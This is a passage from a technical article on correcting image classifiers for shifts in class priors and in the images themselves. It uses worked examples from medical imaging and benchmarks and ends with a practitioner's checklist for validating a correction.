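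Constant factors may not remove all of this bias. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (2025) separates imbalance in the fine-tuning data from imbalance that a model inherits from pretraining. It finds that existing rebalancing methods, including logit adjustment during training, address the fine-tuning imbalance but do not effectively address the inherited one. This may be because a model pretrained on little data about a subject has poor features for it, and a class factor cannot improve those features.

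### When the images change too

The last condition is that examples within each class or group look the same as before. When it holds, a correction can work over a wide range of priors. *Prior2Posterior* tested one network on ImageNet images with different class mixes, from 50:1 in favour of the classes that were common in training to 50:1 in favour of the rare ones. Its correction, which is given the test priors, reached 67.6% accuracy at the first extreme, 54.7% with equally frequent classes and 51.1% at the second extreme. Balanced Softmax, which is designed for equal priors whatever the test mix, reached 62.5%, 52.3% and 39.7%.

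The same correction can add error when the images themselves change. In the earlier example, the classifier detects 80% of cases and gives false alarms on 20% of other images. If a new scanner raises the false-alarm rate to 30% while the true share of cases stays at 20%, the classifier flags 40% of images, and inverting the old confusion matrix gives an estimated share of 33%. Correcting for this estimate makes the classifier flag even more images, although it was already giving too many false alarms.

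A second threshold can reveal the error. Suppose that at a stricter threshold the classifier detects 50% of cases with 5% false alarms, and the scanner does not affect these rates. It then flags 14% of the new images, which implies that 20% are cases. Under pure prior shift, both thresholds should give the same estimate apart from sampling error, so a larger difference means that the images have changed. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have not, because some changes would bias both estimates equally.

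Jang and Chung use an example with four classes to explain why a changed class mix harms methods that recalculate averages from each batch. The classes are centred on the corners of a rectangle. Image corruption moves every point by the same amount, and the method subtracts the average of each test batch. With equal class shares, that average equals the displacement, so subtracting it removes the corruption exactly. If one class makes up 45% of the batch and the opposite one 5%, the average also moves 40% of the way from the rectangle's centre to the common class's corner. Subtracting it then moves the common class towards the boundaries. If that class was one standard deviation from the nearest boundary, the chance of crossing it rises from 16% to 27%.

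The same pattern appeared on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The common classes lost the most accuracy, and the network mainly confused similar classes, such as aeroplanes with ships and cats with dogs. The confusions looked much the same under noise, blur and snow, so the class mix influenced them more than the type of corruption did.

Class factors can correct for some changes in the images. If every image's features move by the same vector v, the log-score of class y changes by w_y · v, where w_y is that class's weight vector in the final layer. For each class, this change is the same for every image, so the right factor cancels it. The change does not depend on class frequencies, so the user cannot calculate the factors from counted or estimated priors and has to fit them on labelled images from the new setting. Even fitted factors cannot restore information that the images have lost. If blur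 reduces the distance between two equally common classes from three standard deviations to two, the best possible accuracy falls from 93% to 84%, whatever the factors.

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tests combined changes on a much larger scale, with more than 500 pairs of training and deployment distributions of images, text and tables. Within a pair, both the class shares and the examples within classes can differ. Many popular methods that retrain a network on unlabelled data from the new setting failed when the class shares changed. Garg, Erickson and colleagues improved these methods by using predicted labels to balance the data during retraining, then correcting the final classifier for the estimated new class shares. This often added 2 to 10 points when the class shares changed greatly, and changed results by less than half a point when they stayed the same. The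 result supports adding rescaling to retraining when the images have changed, but gives little reason to rely on rescaling alone.

The share of patients with a disease often differs between the hospitals where a classifier was developed and those where it is used. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) studied this on 30 medical classification tasks. Ignoring the change led to poorly calibrated probabilities, unsuitable decision thresholds and misleading performance figures. Adjusting the classifier to an estimate of the new prevalence improved its decisions without new labelled images. The study isolates the effect of prevalence, so it does not show how well the adjustment works when the scanners also differ. Class factors did little for FMoW, whose satellite images come from different years.

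Sun and colleagues' method assumes that the distribution of images within each group stays the same, which they call a central weakness. They suggest that this assumption becomes more plausible when the groups are defined by more attributes. For example, a hospital could add the type of scanner, so that a change of scanner becomes a change in group priors. But two disease classes, two sexes and five scanners already make 20 groups, and each needs enough examples. A scanner that was absent from the training data would still produce a new kind of image.

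Labels can also change meaning between hospitals. If one hospital records an effusion at smaller amounts of fluid than another does, an adaptation method may treat the difference as a change in group shares. Its estimate could then fit the unlabelled images well and still lead to the wrong decisions.

### Checking a correction before use

A practitioner can check these conditions with saved predictions and a modest set of labelled examples, preferably from the setting where the classifier will be used.

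1. **Count the independent examples in the smallest group.** For medical images, count patients. Divide the labelled data into one part for fitting and another for checking, and keep all images of a patient in the same part. With fewer than about 100 examples in the smallest group, one factor per class is a safer choice than factors for each cluster.
2. **Compare the average predictions with the training shares.** Use held-out images, weighted to match the training shares. If the two differ by more than sampling error, divide by the average predictions or fit the factors directly. This comparison also reveals whether the training procedure has already corrected for imbalance.
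3. **Calibrate, then test the calibration.** Fit a temperature with and without class constants, and keep the version with the lower logarithmic loss on the checking part. Weight both parts to the training shares if their class mix differs.
4. **Look for changes within classes.** With labelled examples from the new setting, compare each class's predicted probabilities with those from the old setting. Without labels, estimate the new priors at several thresholds. If the estimates disagree clearly, collect labels before correcting anything.
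5. **Refit the factors on resampled data.** Draw many samples with replacement from the fitting part and fit the factors on each. If they vary widely, use a smaller radius or fewer factors.
6. **Compare the corrected and original predictions on the checking part.** Compare them image by image, which removes much of the noise. If the correction fixes 12 of 100 rare-group images and spoils 2, the gain is 10 points with a standard error of 3.6. Compute the accuracy at each set of priors that could plausibly occur, including the current one, because the correction may help at some and do harm at others.
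7. **Repeat the checks after any change of equipment, labelling practice, model or prompt.** A change in class frequencies alone may need only new factors, but a change in the images can require new labels or retraining.
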